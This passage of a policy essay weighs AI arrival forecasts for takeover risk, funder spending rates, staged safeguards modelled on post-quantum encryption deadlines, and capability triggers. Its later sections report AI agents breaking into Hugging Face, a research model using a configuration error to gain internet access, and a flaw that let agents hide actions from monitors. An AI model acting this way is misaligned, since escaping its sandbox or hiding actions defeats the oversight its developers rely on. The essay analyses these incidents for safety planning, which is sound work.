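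For work on the quality of the future, the two authors tentatively favour later dates, such as 2045. They can't tell whether such work achieves more if AI comes early or late, but they think a takeover is less likely if it comes late, so the improvements are more likely to matter. The optimist in the previous section put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if AI arrives early and 5% if it arrives late. If that catastrophe is a takeover, the same improvement is worth 1.9 times as much in the late case. For the pessimist, who put the risks at 99% and 60%, it is worth 40 times as much.

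A takeover could also be less likely if AI comes soon. Today's models learn from human writing, so it may be easier to teach human values to them than to, say, a system trained from scratch to win strategy games. The later AI arrives, the more likely developers are to have moved to another method. Taylor and MacAskill still expect the overall risk to fall with time.

Taylor's and MacAskill's very different totals don't affect which date is best for takeover work, because that depends only on the ratios between dates, but they do affect which kind of work to choose. If the risk of takeover in 2035 is 30%, Taylor's total makes raising the value of the future by 0.01 worth about two and a half times as much as cutting the risk by one percentage point, and MacAskill's makes it worth about ten times as much. Someone who shares MacAskill's pessimism about the future may therefore switch to a different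 kind of work and so aim at a later date.

In his reply to Ord's Forethought essay, Greenblatt says he has most sympathy with this objection. He accepts that his advice to focus on early arrival would be weaker if a large share of work should go to improving the future and if such work mattered more at later dates. He currently believes neither, but is very uncertain.

### Projects that take five years or more

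Ord's separate argument for late dates is that some of the best projects are slow. One example is the book mentioned earlier, which takes five years but keeps 80% of its value on his forecast. Another is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to give to charity. Over the next 17 years it gained more than 10,000 members, whose combined donations far exceed what he could have given alone.

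In the Forethought essay, he guesses that an option that takes five to ten years, if it was someone's best before considering the chance that AI arrives early, would still be their best about half the time afterwards, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next one. The table shows how much better a slow project has to be than one that produces benefits immediately to be worth choosing.

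| Project takes | Ord's forecast | Kokotajlo's January forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 10 years | about 1.7 times | about 3.7 times |

These figures don't account for neglect, which Ord thinks can be an even bigger reason to prefer quick projects. His guess seems reasonable for someone who shares his forecast, but a ten-year project is much harder to justify under Kokotajlo's forecast.

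Ord also advises people to prepare for how different the world may be if AI comes late. He says they should be more willing to consider policies that couldn't pass today and less willing to compromise their values to please current company and government leaders. He also recommends spending less time on daily AI news.

Ord tentatively suggests that specialists may over-prepare for early arrival, while the rest of the world under-prepares. He admits that he doesn't know how specialists divide their work.

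One reader replied that specialists hedge too little. The reader argued that much of the research on problems other than alignment assumes people will have years to use the results, and that almost none of it considers how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. The reader would prefer to hedge by pausing AI development. Both complaints could be correct, because a field can produce many urgent appeals about alignment while its other research assumes plenty of time.

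### How fast should funders spend?

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer modelled a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on gaining influence over AI development, and invests the rest. Each extra dollar spent in a given year brings a smaller gain, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

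Research and influence together determine how prepared people are. The chance of success rises with preparedness, slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI arrives that year by the chance of success given how prepared people are by then. The best schedule is the one with the highest total over all years.

The next table gives the best average spending per year from 2022 to 2030, as a share of the funder's capital. It shows a range where Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure.

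| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% a year. With medium safety difficulty and a median forecast of 2030, the best spending schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year. With a median of 2040 it did 15% better, and with high safety difficulty and a median of 2050 it did less than 2% better. The forecast therefore affects both how fast a funder should spend and how much it loses by spending at the wrong rate.

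The median matters most when safety is hard, presumably because of the S-shaped curve. If AGI is decades away, a funder can let its money grow until it has enough to reach the steep part of the curve, but if AGI is near, the funder has to spend now or not at all.

Even a funder who expects AGI soon might save money in case it comes late, like the pessimist who "plays to the outs". In the model, this is only occasionally the best strategy. One such case requires that the chance of success is low now but can rise steeply within a few decades, that other dangers are small, and that influence is either unimportant or not much more expensive later.

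A commenter who reviewed the model thought its errors were large enough to make the numbers unreliable. For instance, the value of spending after a final warning that AGI was close seemed to depend on the unit used to measure money. One of the modellers replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning. The reviewer also noted that real funders must consider how others will respond, and had reached different conclusions by treating the problem as a game between funders. Another commenter doubted that there were enough good projects to absorb so much money, and worried that funders would get a reputation for waste.

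*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents an earlier model that never recommends spending more than 5% a year, even with an aggressive forecast, and warns that the model is wrong but might still be useful. Both models imply that funders should tend to spend faster if AGI comes sooner, which seems plausible, but the gap between 5% and 35% is too wide for funders to set a budget from either one.

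MacAskill also argues for saving money until AI systems can fully replace human workers, because each dollar would then buy more. According to *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (2026), he would still spend perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year now. The post's objection, published by Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, is that many people with shares in AI companies have promised to give but haven't yet.

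In its example, a donor with $1 billion could provide half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown to $10 billion, other donors' holdings will have grown too, and the $10 billion will be about 1% of a trillion dollars in yearly giving. If a donor's impact depends on their share of the total, as the post assumes, waiting is worthwhile only if the later year's giving matters at least 50 times as much as this year's. AI workers could conceivably make it matter that much. But the post also argues that people would already have lost their influence by then. That is also the reason for setting a deadline before arrival.

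### One person's date and a community's dates

In *AGI Timelines in Governance* (2022), Campos and Ace recommended different work depending on whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. They favoured persuading AI companies and senior researchers if it would arrive before then, and general recruitment, links with Chinese researchers and work with governments if it would arrive later. A commenter, alexrjl, objected that nobody should plan around a single date when the uncertainty is so large.

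Siméon Campos, who supplied the ideas for the post, agreed about large funders. He expected AGI fairly soon but wanted funders to hedge, for example by supporting AI safety in China. But he thought optimising for every possible date would demand too much of individuals, and even of whole organisations. He thought they should choose a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem.

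This seems right, because one person's work is usually too small to use up the best opportunities to prepare for any date, while a large funder does use them up. Suppose ten people work on AI safety, and early arrival has a 40% chance and late arrival a 60% chance. The first person preparing for either case adds 1 unit of value if it happens, the second adds 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. If all ten prepare for late arrival, the tenth adds an expected 0.06 units (0.6 × 1/10). That person would add an expected 0.4 units (0.4 × 1) by preparing for early arrival instead, even though it is less likely.

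The best date for one person to work towards therefore depends on the forecast, the person's skills and what everyone else is doing. The disagreement between Ord and the reader who wanted more hedging is hard to settle because it is partly about how specialists currently divide their time, which nobody seems to have measured.

### What this means for ministries and legislatures

A ministry responsible for one safeguard is in a similar position to an individual. It has to hire staff and write rules for a particular date, because preparing fully for every possible date would waste effort. A legislature or cabinet is more like a large funder, since it can set different dates for different safeguards. If each ministry chooses alone, they may all choose the median and none will be ready for early arrival, so someone in central government has to check the dates as a set.

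A government can't hedge quite as freely as a funder. A funder can pay one team to prepare for 2028 and another to prepare for 2040, but a ban on some kind of training is either in force or not. A government therefore has to hedge mostly by setting different dates for different safeguards.

Taylor and MacAskill's advice suggests which arrival dates some public bodies should plan for. A testing institute with experienced staff can plan for early arrival, like a researcher who already knows the field. A research council is more like a funder and can plan for around 2035. Officials who protect elections and courts from AI-assisted coups have a reason to consider later dates too, but a coup could also follow early arrival, when Taylor thinks the American risk is highest.

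Ministries may also need forecasts of different events. An employment ministry should plan for the permanent unemployment of half the population, while the authority that licenses training runs should plan for systems that could take over if misaligned. Ord gives both as examples of transformative AI, along with a doubling of the rate of technological progress. In the discussion of the Forethought essay, one reader thought these could be years apart. Another replied that by the time AI had caused the unemployment and the faster progress, it would also be speeding up AI research so much that vastly superhuman systems would soon follow. The first reader became less certain, but still found a long gap plausible.

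Campos and Ace gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came by 2030, since public opinion changes slowly and legislation takes years. Haydn Belfield, another commenter, still expected governments to be central. He compared AI with cyber weapons, where states came to direct the largest attacks even though people in the 1990s had expected private companies to dominate. He also pointed to the EU's AI Act, then still a draft.

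Belfield was right that governments would regulate advanced AI before 2030. Both the EU and New York have since passed laws that do so. But Campos and Ace counted only measures at least as strong as forcing companies to isolate their most advanced models during training, and neither law goes that far. A legislature that wants such a measure in place in case advanced AI arrives early would have to move much faster than the EU did with the AI Act, or give an existing regulator the power to impose it.

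## Can a schedule cover both early and late arrival?

A government can hedge by dividing its money between preparations for early and late arrival, or by giving each safeguard its own deadline.

### Dividing a budget between arrival dates

Suppose a funder splits a budget between preparing for the early, middle and late arrival of transformative AI. Suppose also that every doubling of the money spent on a period adds the same amount to the chance of success if AI arrives then. The value of spending x on a period is then proportional to

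probability × leverage × log(x)

An extra pound spent on a period adds value in proportion to probability × leverage / x, where x is the amount already allocated to that period. The funder should move money to the periods where this value is higher until it is equal for all three. In the best split, each period's share of the budget is therefore proportional to its probability times its leverage.

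Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early and a 40% chance of arriving in each of two later periods, and effort does twice as much good if AI arrives early. Multiplying each probability by the relative good that effort does gives 0.2 × 2, 0.4 × 1 and 0.4 × 1, which all equal 0.4, so each period gets a third of the budget. If effort did the same good in every period, early arrival would get only a fifth.

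The next table shows the loss from other splits in this example. The loss is the share of a well-divided budget that the funder could have thrown away and still matched the result of the split shown.

| Early / middle / late | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|
| 33 / 33 / 33 | none |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 5% |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 13% |
| 5 / 47.5 / 47.5 | 33% |
| 1 / 49.5 / 49.5 | 60% |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 61% |

A funder who ignores the difference in leverage loses only 5%, so the dispute over leverage matters less for a budget than one might expect, as long as every period gets more than a token amount.

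Leverage has to exclude neglect here, because the logarithm already gives more weight to money where people have spent little. If there are other funders, a funder should apply the rule to everyone's combined spending. Suppose others have put £50 million into early arrival and £10 million into each of the other two periods, and a new funder has £30 million. The ideal split of the combined £100 million is about £33 million per period. Early arrival already has more than that, so the new funder should give £15 million to each of the others.

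An even split can fail when small amounts achieve nothing, as with the 500 people in the earlier example. A funder who divides £30 million equally among three periods can't build a £20 million testing laboratory for any of them.

### A date for each safeguard

Under the cost-ratio rule, safeguards that are cheap and easy to reverse should be ready by a date in the early tail of the forecast, and expensive or hard-to-reverse ones by a date closer to the median. The cost ratios and lead times below are invented for illustration. The dates are based on Kokotajlo's January forecast for TED-AI and Ord's forecast for transformative AI.

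| Measure | Cost ratio | Quantile | Lead time | Kokotajlo: target | Kokotajlo: start by | Ord: target | Ord: start by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report large training runs | 9 | 10% | 1 year | end of 2027 | end of 2026 | 2029 | 2028 |
| Public testing laboratory | 4 | 20% | 2 years | August 2028 | August 2026 | 2031 | 2029 |
| Licences for the largest training runs | 2 | 33% | 3 years | July 2029 | July 2026 | 2034 | 2031 |
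| Detailed technical standards | 1 | 50% | 3 years | end of 2030 | end of 2027 | 2038 | 2035 |

On Kokotajlo's dates, work on the licences has to start first, although they are due third. A bill that lists only target dates would not show this.

If every safeguard is on time, there is a 10% chance that AI arrives before any of them works. There is another 10% chance that only the reporting duty is in force, a 13% chance that only the reporting duty and the laboratory are in place, and a 17% chance that only the standards are missing. In the remaining 50% of cases, all four are ready. These chances are the same for both forecasts because the targets are quantiles. Setting all four dates at the median would leave a 50% chance of having nothing in place. Setting them all at the tenth percentile would reduce that to 10%, but the government would probably pay for licences and standards years before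 it needed them.

The measures may also depend on each other. If the licensing office needs the laboratory's tests to judge applications, a delay at the laboratory also delays the licences. That is a reason to open the laboratory earlier than its cost ratio alone would imply.

### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

Governments already have a staged schedule to prepare for another technology with an unknown arrival date, a quantum computer powerful enough to break many of the public-key cryptography methods in use. Public-key cryptography protects web traffic and lets computers check that software updates are genuine. Peter Shor published algorithms in 1994 that such a computer could use to break these methods, but as far as anyone knows, nobody has built one.

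*Post-quantum cryptography* is designed to resist these attacks and runs on ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for it in August 2024. Previous cryptographic transitions took 10 to 20 years from standardisation to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. At that pace, this one would finish between 2034 and 2044.

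Attackers can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they have a quantum computer. *Mosca's inequality*, which Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, describe as a common way to judge the urgency of switching, takes account of this. An organisation may be unable to protect its data if

years the data must stay secret + years to migrate > years until the threat

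Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 8 years and the quantum computer arrives in 15. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 18 years, three more than the time available, so records sent in the last three years of the migration will become readable while they are still sensitive. To protect them all, the hospital would have to finish migrating in five years.

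The inequality adds one term to the earlier subtraction for start dates. The last chance to protect a record comes ten years before the quantum computer arrives, and the work has to begin eight years before that. But the inequality treats the arrival date as a single number, so someone still has to choose a quantile.

### Which quantiles did the authorities choose?

The main American dates come from a June 2026 executive order and NIST's road map, which became final in October 2026. The British dates come from the National Cyber Security Centre's *Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*. The EU dates come from *A Coordinated Implementation Roadmap for the Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2025), by the NIS Cooperation Group, where member states coordinate on cybersecurity.

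| Authority | Plans ready | Most sensitive systems | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | autumn 2026 | encryption keys by end of 2030, digital signatures by end of 2031 | 2035 |
| UK | 2028 | start of 2031 | 2035 |
| EU | end of 2026 | end of 2030 | end of 2035, as far as feasible for low-risk uses |

NIST has added an intermediate stage. After 2030 it will "deprecate" the old methods, and after 2035 it will "disallow" them. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) explains that organisations can keep using deprecated methods but must assess the risk and decide whether to accept it. The earlier deadlines still apply to the most sensitive federal systems.

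The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, publishes a yearly survey that asks experts when a quantum computer will be able to break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption, within 24 hours. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, by Mosca and Piani, reports an average chance of 28 to 49% within ten years and 51 to 70% within fifteen. The low end of each range comes from a reading of the 26 experts' answers that is pessimistic about the technology, and the high end from an optimistic one.

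In the next table, these periods start at the end of 2025. The estimates for dates before 2035 assume that probability grows as in the optimistic reading of the 2024 survey, which gave 14% within five years and 34% within ten.

| Deadline | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|
| End of 2029 | 9th to 16th |
| End of 2030 | 12th to 20th |
| End of 2031 | 15th to 26th |
| End of 2035 | 28th to 49th |

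The first wave of deadlines falls in the early tail and the second falls closer to the median, as the cost-ratio rule would suggest for systems of unequal importance. By that rule, a deadline at the end of 2030 implies that being a year late is between four and seven times as bad as being a year early. A deadline at the end of 2035 implies a ratio between 1 and about 2.6.

The authorities didn't choose their dates this way, though. The NCSC set its 2035 date by allowing ten years for standards and products to mature and for people to adopt them. The EU roadmap justifies its 2035 date partly by citing the American and British ones, so the agreement among the three is weak evidence that 2035 is right.

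The EU's 2030 date comes from a forecast. A study for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security concluded that such a computer would probably be feasible by 2040. In the mailing-list thread *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (2025), Kaveh Bashiri clarified on the study team's behalf that this meant a high probability within 16 years. The roadmap then calls for protection to start by the end of 2030 for data that must stay secret for at least ten years.

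That seems too late for these secrets. A message sent with the old encryption at the end of 2030 has to stay secret until the end of 2040, and the surveyed experts see a 51 to 70% chance that somebody can read it by then. The deadline is therefore at or beyond the median for ten-year secrets. Limiting the chance of exposure to about 15% would have required switching around 2020, before the standards existed. According to the roadmap itself, its date may not always be early enough. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information officer of the US Department of Energy, makes a similar complaint about the American deadline of 2031.

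These percentiles also depend on whose forecast one uses. According to *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report* (2025), Congress's audit office put the threat 10 to 20 years away in June 2025, which would make 2030 a very cautious date. Ivezic (2026), in a review also called *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, thinks the survey probably underestimates the danger. The survey covers only RSA-2048, although elliptic-curve cryptography, another common method, takes fewer quantum resources to break. It also closed before several important results came out in early 2026.

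### How the encryption dates moved

The optimistic estimate of the chance within ten years was 27% in the 2022 survey, 31% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 49% in 2025. Some of this rise occurred because each survey's ten-year window ends a year later than the last. The 2024 estimates rise by about four percentage points a year between the fifth and tenth years, so roughly four of the 15 points gained in 2025 would have appeared without any change of opinion. The panel also shrank from 32 experts to 26, and Ivezic warns that two or three people changing their answers could noticeably move the average.

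Two companies acted before the US government did. In March 2026, Google announced that it would complete its own migration by 2029 (SiliconANGLE, *Google sets 2029 timeline for post-quantum cryptography migration*, 2026). In April, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, adopted the same target year (Cloudflare, 2026). It cited a much faster algorithm from Google for breaking elliptic-curve cryptography, and an estimate by the company Oratomic that one type of quantum computer could break it with only about 10,000 qubits, the basic units of quantum information.

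The new forecast also changed the order of Cloudflare's work. An attacker can record a message now and decrypt it later, but can't forge a digital signature until the quantum computer exists. Cloudflare had therefore upgraded encryption first, starting in 2022. While the threat was distant, the company thought upgrading signatures would add "only effort". It now gives top priority to signatures and other authentication, because a forged login or software update could let an attacker take over a system.

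The US government followed in June. In 2022 it had aimed to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035, but the new order requires agencies to protect their most important systems by 2030 and 2031. But an earlier deadline doesn't make agencies ready. The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026) mentions an October report by the audit office that found agencies inadequately prepared. For example, they had not fully identified their vulnerable systems.

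In the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Cybersecurity Coalition Shares Views on EU Roadmap on Post-Quantum Cryptography*, an industry group asks for a single 2035 deadline instead of staged ones, because member states will probably classify risks differently and the same product could face different deadlines from country to country. Staged AI rules would have the same problem. Governments could reduce it by agreeing on common risk categories, whereas a single late date would leave the most sensitive data exposed for longer.

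Moving early can also mean adopting something that doesn't work. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* reports that two Belgian researchers broke SIKE, a candidate for standardisation, in 62 minutes. The EU roadmap therefore recommends that, where possible, organisations use hybrids, which combine an old method with a new one and are as secure as the stronger of the two. AI regulators could similarly keep existing checks in force while they try out new ones.

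### Where the comparison with AI fails

The replacement for vulnerable encryption already exists, so the schedule is mainly about how quickly people install it. Nobody has an equivalent standard for keeping a superhuman AI system under control. A government can set a deadline for such a standard, but researchers may not develop one in time, however much money they have.

A late migration is also better than none. If the quantum computer arrives in 2033 and a bank switches in 2035, attackers may read its old messages and abuse its systems for two years, but the switch still protects what comes afterwards. Most of the damage therefore grows with each year of delay. But a safeguard against permanently losing control of AI is useless if it arrives two years after control is lost. Deadlines for these safeguards should therefore be earlier than the encryption dates suggest.

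Acting early on encryption also has fewer downsides than halting AI development early. The roadmap calls many of the first steps "no-regret" moves because they improve security even if the quantum computer never arrives. The migration also doesn't delay any benefits of quantum computing, whereas a halt would delay the benefits of AI. The encryption schedule is therefore a better guide for reporting duties and model security than for a halt.

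### When does it pay to wait for information?

A government might prefer to wait until it knows more. Kenneth Arrow, who co-wrote the inventory paper discussed earlier, studied this choice with Anthony Fisher in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop land whose value in its natural state is still uncertain. A developer can build next year on land left alone this year, but can't restore wilderness after building on it. They showed that the chance to learn more is therefore a reason to hold off, even for a planner who doesn't mind risk. They called the value of keeping the choice open *quasi-option value*.

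Irreversibility can be a reason to restrict AI early or to wait. A dangerous system may do irreversible harm, which is a reason to restrict it until people know more. But some rules have effects that lawmakers can't undo, such as encouraging a rival country to build its own chip industry, and that is a reason to delay those rules.

Suppose a rule costs 2 in its first year and 8 over the rest of its life. There is a 30% chance that the AI systems it covers are dangerous, and after a year everyone will know. If they are dangerous and the government waits, there is a chance q of an irreversible loss of 100 during that year. The expected costs are:

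- **Permanent rule now:** 10
- **Rule now, with repeal after a year if the systems are safe:** 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 4.4
- **Wait a year, then regulate if they are dangerous:** 0.3 × 8 + 0.3 × 100q = 2.4 + 30q

If the only available rule is permanent, acting now is better than waiting only when q is above about 25%. If the government can repeal the rule, that threshold falls to about 7%. A clause that makes repeal easy therefore strengthens the case for acting early, provided companies can go back to what they were doing before.

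Ord warns that the uncertainty may last until events are under way. A minister who waits for agreement that AGI is close may therefore still be waiting when it exists. In the Forethought essay, Ord compares the approach to AGI with a hike up into a cloud. The mist thickens gradually, so the hikers can't agree on when they enter it, although they can all tell later that they have come out above it. Some people already argue that today's systems count as AGI.

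To include this objection in the example, suppose that waiting a year has only a 10% chance of settling the question and that, if it doesn't, the government will keep or adopt the rule anyway. The next table shows how large q must be for acting now to be better than waiting.

| Type of rule | The year settles the question | 10% chance that it does |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 25% | about 9% |
| Repealable | 7% | 7% |

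Ord's point greatly weakens the case for delaying a permanent rule, but it doesn't affect the case for delaying a repealable one, because the government can use what it learns whether or not the rule is in force.

Information can also become scarcer as the danger approaches. Cloudflare quotes quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson's warning that people will at some point stop publishing detailed estimates of what it takes to break encryption, for fear of helping attackers. Cloudflare thinks that point has passed, because both Google and Oratomic withheld important details. AI companies have similar reasons to keep their strongest systems secret.

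Ord's argument is less convincing for information about the safeguards themselves. Long before anyone knows when AI will arrive, officials can learn whether a reporting threshold catches the right companies, but they usually have to try the threshold to find out, and waiting would teach them little. The encryption schedules use pilots for this purpose. The American order, for example, has NIST run a pilot migration of its own systems by the end of 2027.

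### How often should governments revise the schedule?

Every review has a cost R, which includes officials' time and the disruption to companies that planned for the old date. But without reviews, the deadline drifts away from the best date as forecasts change. Suppose being δ years away from that date costs about cδ²/2, and the best date moves randomly by a typical amount σ each year. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to the time since the last review. With τ years between reviews, the average yearly cost is

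R / τ + cσ²τ / 4

This is lowest when

τ = 2 × √(R / (cσ²))

For a safeguard with a cost ratio of 3 in Kokotajlo's January forecast, c is about 0.7 times the cost of an early year. If the best date typically moves by two years over the course of a year, and a review costs half as much as an early year, the government should review the date about every ten months. If a review costs as much as two early years, the interval should be about twenty months. These are rough estimates, but they suggest reviewing the date every year or two rather than every month or every decade. The government should hold reviews twice as often if forecasts become twice as volatile.

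Frequent revision can do more harm than R indicates. When the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI, companies that had prepared on time had paid for work that their competitors could put off. If companies come to expect such postponements, many will wait to see whether a deadline holds, and even a well-chosen date won't produce working safeguards.

A ministry could also lose time by following every update. A ministry that paused work on a three-year safeguard in response to Kokotajlo's January forecast would have lost ten months by November, when his group's median was three years earlier.

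When a late deadline does more harm than an early one, it makes sense to require more evidence to postpone a deadline than to bring it forward. For example, a government could bring a date forward after one review supports doing so, but postpone it only after two consecutive reviews support the delay. It can also limit which dates move. In 2026, the US brought forward the dates for its most sensitive systems but kept 2035 for the rest, so the owners of those systems could keep their plans.

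Some news doesn't require a change to the schedule. In December 2026 the US National Security Agency issued an advisory about a threat to certain cryptographic systems already in use. The NCSC responded the next day by urging organisations to finish their highest-priority work by 1 January 2031, the date it had already set.

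## Would capability triggers work better than calendar dates?

Officials who set dates have to keep revising them as forecasts change. An alternative is a *capability trigger*, a rule that takes effect when AI reaches a measured capability, whenever that happens. Kokotajlo and Ord had median forecasts about eight years apart in early 2026, but they could support the same trigger without either having to accept the other's forecast.

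### From if-then commitments to safety frameworks

Most trigger proposals are *if-then commitments*. Holden Karnofsky's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) defines these as promises that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place. If they aren't ready, the developer may have to delay. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide a novice through making a chemical weapon until it can prevent that use. The aim is to prepare for catastrophes without slowing down models that can't cause them. In December, Karnofsky (2024) discussed which capabilities could serve as tripwires.

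Two leading developers had already written rules like this for themselves. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model is rated "High" for hacking ability if it can attack well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if it can find and exploit such flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a goal. A Critical model requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

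### The warning has to last as long as the response takes

A trigger works only if the safeguard is running before the harm occurs. Let W be the warning time, from the moment a test reveals the capability until the harm could happen. The condition is

W ≥ lead time of the response

The warning from a capability trigger begins when somebody sees the test result, which can be after the capability first exists. A company that tests every three months can lose up to three months of warning.

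The warning time also depends on how far the trigger is below the dangerous level. If the measured capability doubles every D months, then

W = D × log₂(dangerous level / trigger level)

The table shows the METR task length at which a trigger would have to be set for a company control that takes six weeks and for three of the lead times given earlier. It uses Kokotajlo's doubling time of four months and assumes that the danger begins at his threshold for an automated coder, tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours).

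| Response | Lead time | Doublings needed | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company control | 6 weeks | about 0.35 | about 1,600 hours |
| Law at the pace of New York's RAISE Act | 22 months | 5.5 | 44 hours |
| Law at the pace of the EU AI Act's first bans | 46 months | 11.5 | 41 minutes |
| Treaty at the pace of the Chemical Weapons Convention | 51 months | 12.75 | 17 minutes |

The company can wait until the danger is close, but the EU would have to start when AI could only do tasks that take less than an hour, and a parliament would be hard to convince that this was a sign of danger. The Mythos preview completed 3.1-hour tasks 80% of the time in May 2026, so the two lowest triggers would already have fired.

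Faster progress shortens the warning a trigger gives. In autumn 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the doubling time falls from four months to two, the 44-hour trigger gives 11 months of warning instead of 22. Triggers therefore adapt only partly to the pace of progress, because they start the response at the right level of capability but don't shorten the time it takes.

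### A company control that takes weeks

OpenAI's Astra model is probably the best test so far of a capability trigger inside a company. On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for Astra. The next day, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stricter isolation and monitoring, and a pause in any internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new rules. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named Astra the company's first Critical model.

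OpenAI therefore had controls it considered adequate for that run about three weeks after the warning, and before it released the model. Because it acted on a result it couldn't rule out, it started 25 days earlier than if it had waited for confirmation. Before any of its models was rated High, OpenAI was already planning as though each new one could reach that level, and it had been tightening security since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

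OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers and reports that the controls caused long delays to research.

Three weeks probably underestimates the lead time. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. If the controls did not work properly until then, the lead time was eight weeks. Later that month METR and Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its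 production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

The trigger did worse in the case of the Hugging Face attack. The attack took place almost four weeks before OpenAI suspected that any of its models was Critical, so the Critical threshold gave no warning of it. Astra was not involved. OpenAI had treated models as High since February, and it believes that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented the attack. If so, the High rating came in time, but the protections it had prompted did not cover the internal test in which the attack began.

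### A law or treaty that takes years

About seven months passed between OpenAI's first High model in February and its first Critical one in September. Suppose a legislature had started work on a law when it learned of the High rating. The law would take effect in December 2027 at New York's pace, fifteen months after Astra's Critical rating, and in December 2029 at the pace of the EU's first bans. To have a law in effect by September 2026, New York would have had to start in November 2024 and the EU in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT.

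The seven months come from one company's judgement of one kind of capability, and other thresholds may be further apart. But they would have to be about three times as far apart for New York and more than six times for the EU. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasting AI's "lightning pace" with legislation that "moves very slowly".

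*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* tries to avoid the delay by having governments sign a treaty in advance, with restrictions that begin only if somebody finds "red-line" capabilities in a frontier system. It argues that the legal framework has to exist beforehand because another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 invention behind modern language models, might make AGI possible within a few months of training.

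A reader of the same proposal, posted as *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, described it as racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop. The reader also asked how countries would verify each other's compliance. This second objection seems more serious. Governments could set the red line earlier, but if inspectors need two years to learn how to monitor data centres, the lead time has to include those two years even if every country has already signed.

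### Can anyone measure the threshold?

A trigger needs a test that still works near the threshold. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In the example above, New York's trigger is at 44 hours, and the company's is at about 100 times METR's limit. METR's tasks could therefore support triggers only for the slow responses, and those triggers would already have been reached.

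OpenAI had a similar problem with Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities extend beyond the test, and OpenAI also worried that the test was contaminated, which usually means that a model has seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and had experts try Astra against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra's Critical rating depended partly on expert judgement, which is harder for a regulator to check than a test score.

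On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed industry-wide thresholds that developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. The main measure, combined with other evaluations, would be *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts the next words of a text.

Perplexity has the advantage that a model can't max it out, as it can a benchmark, by answering every question. However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The second problem seems serious, since better reasoning could make a model much more dangerous without moving it past a threshold. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's figures, because they come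 from its internal code.

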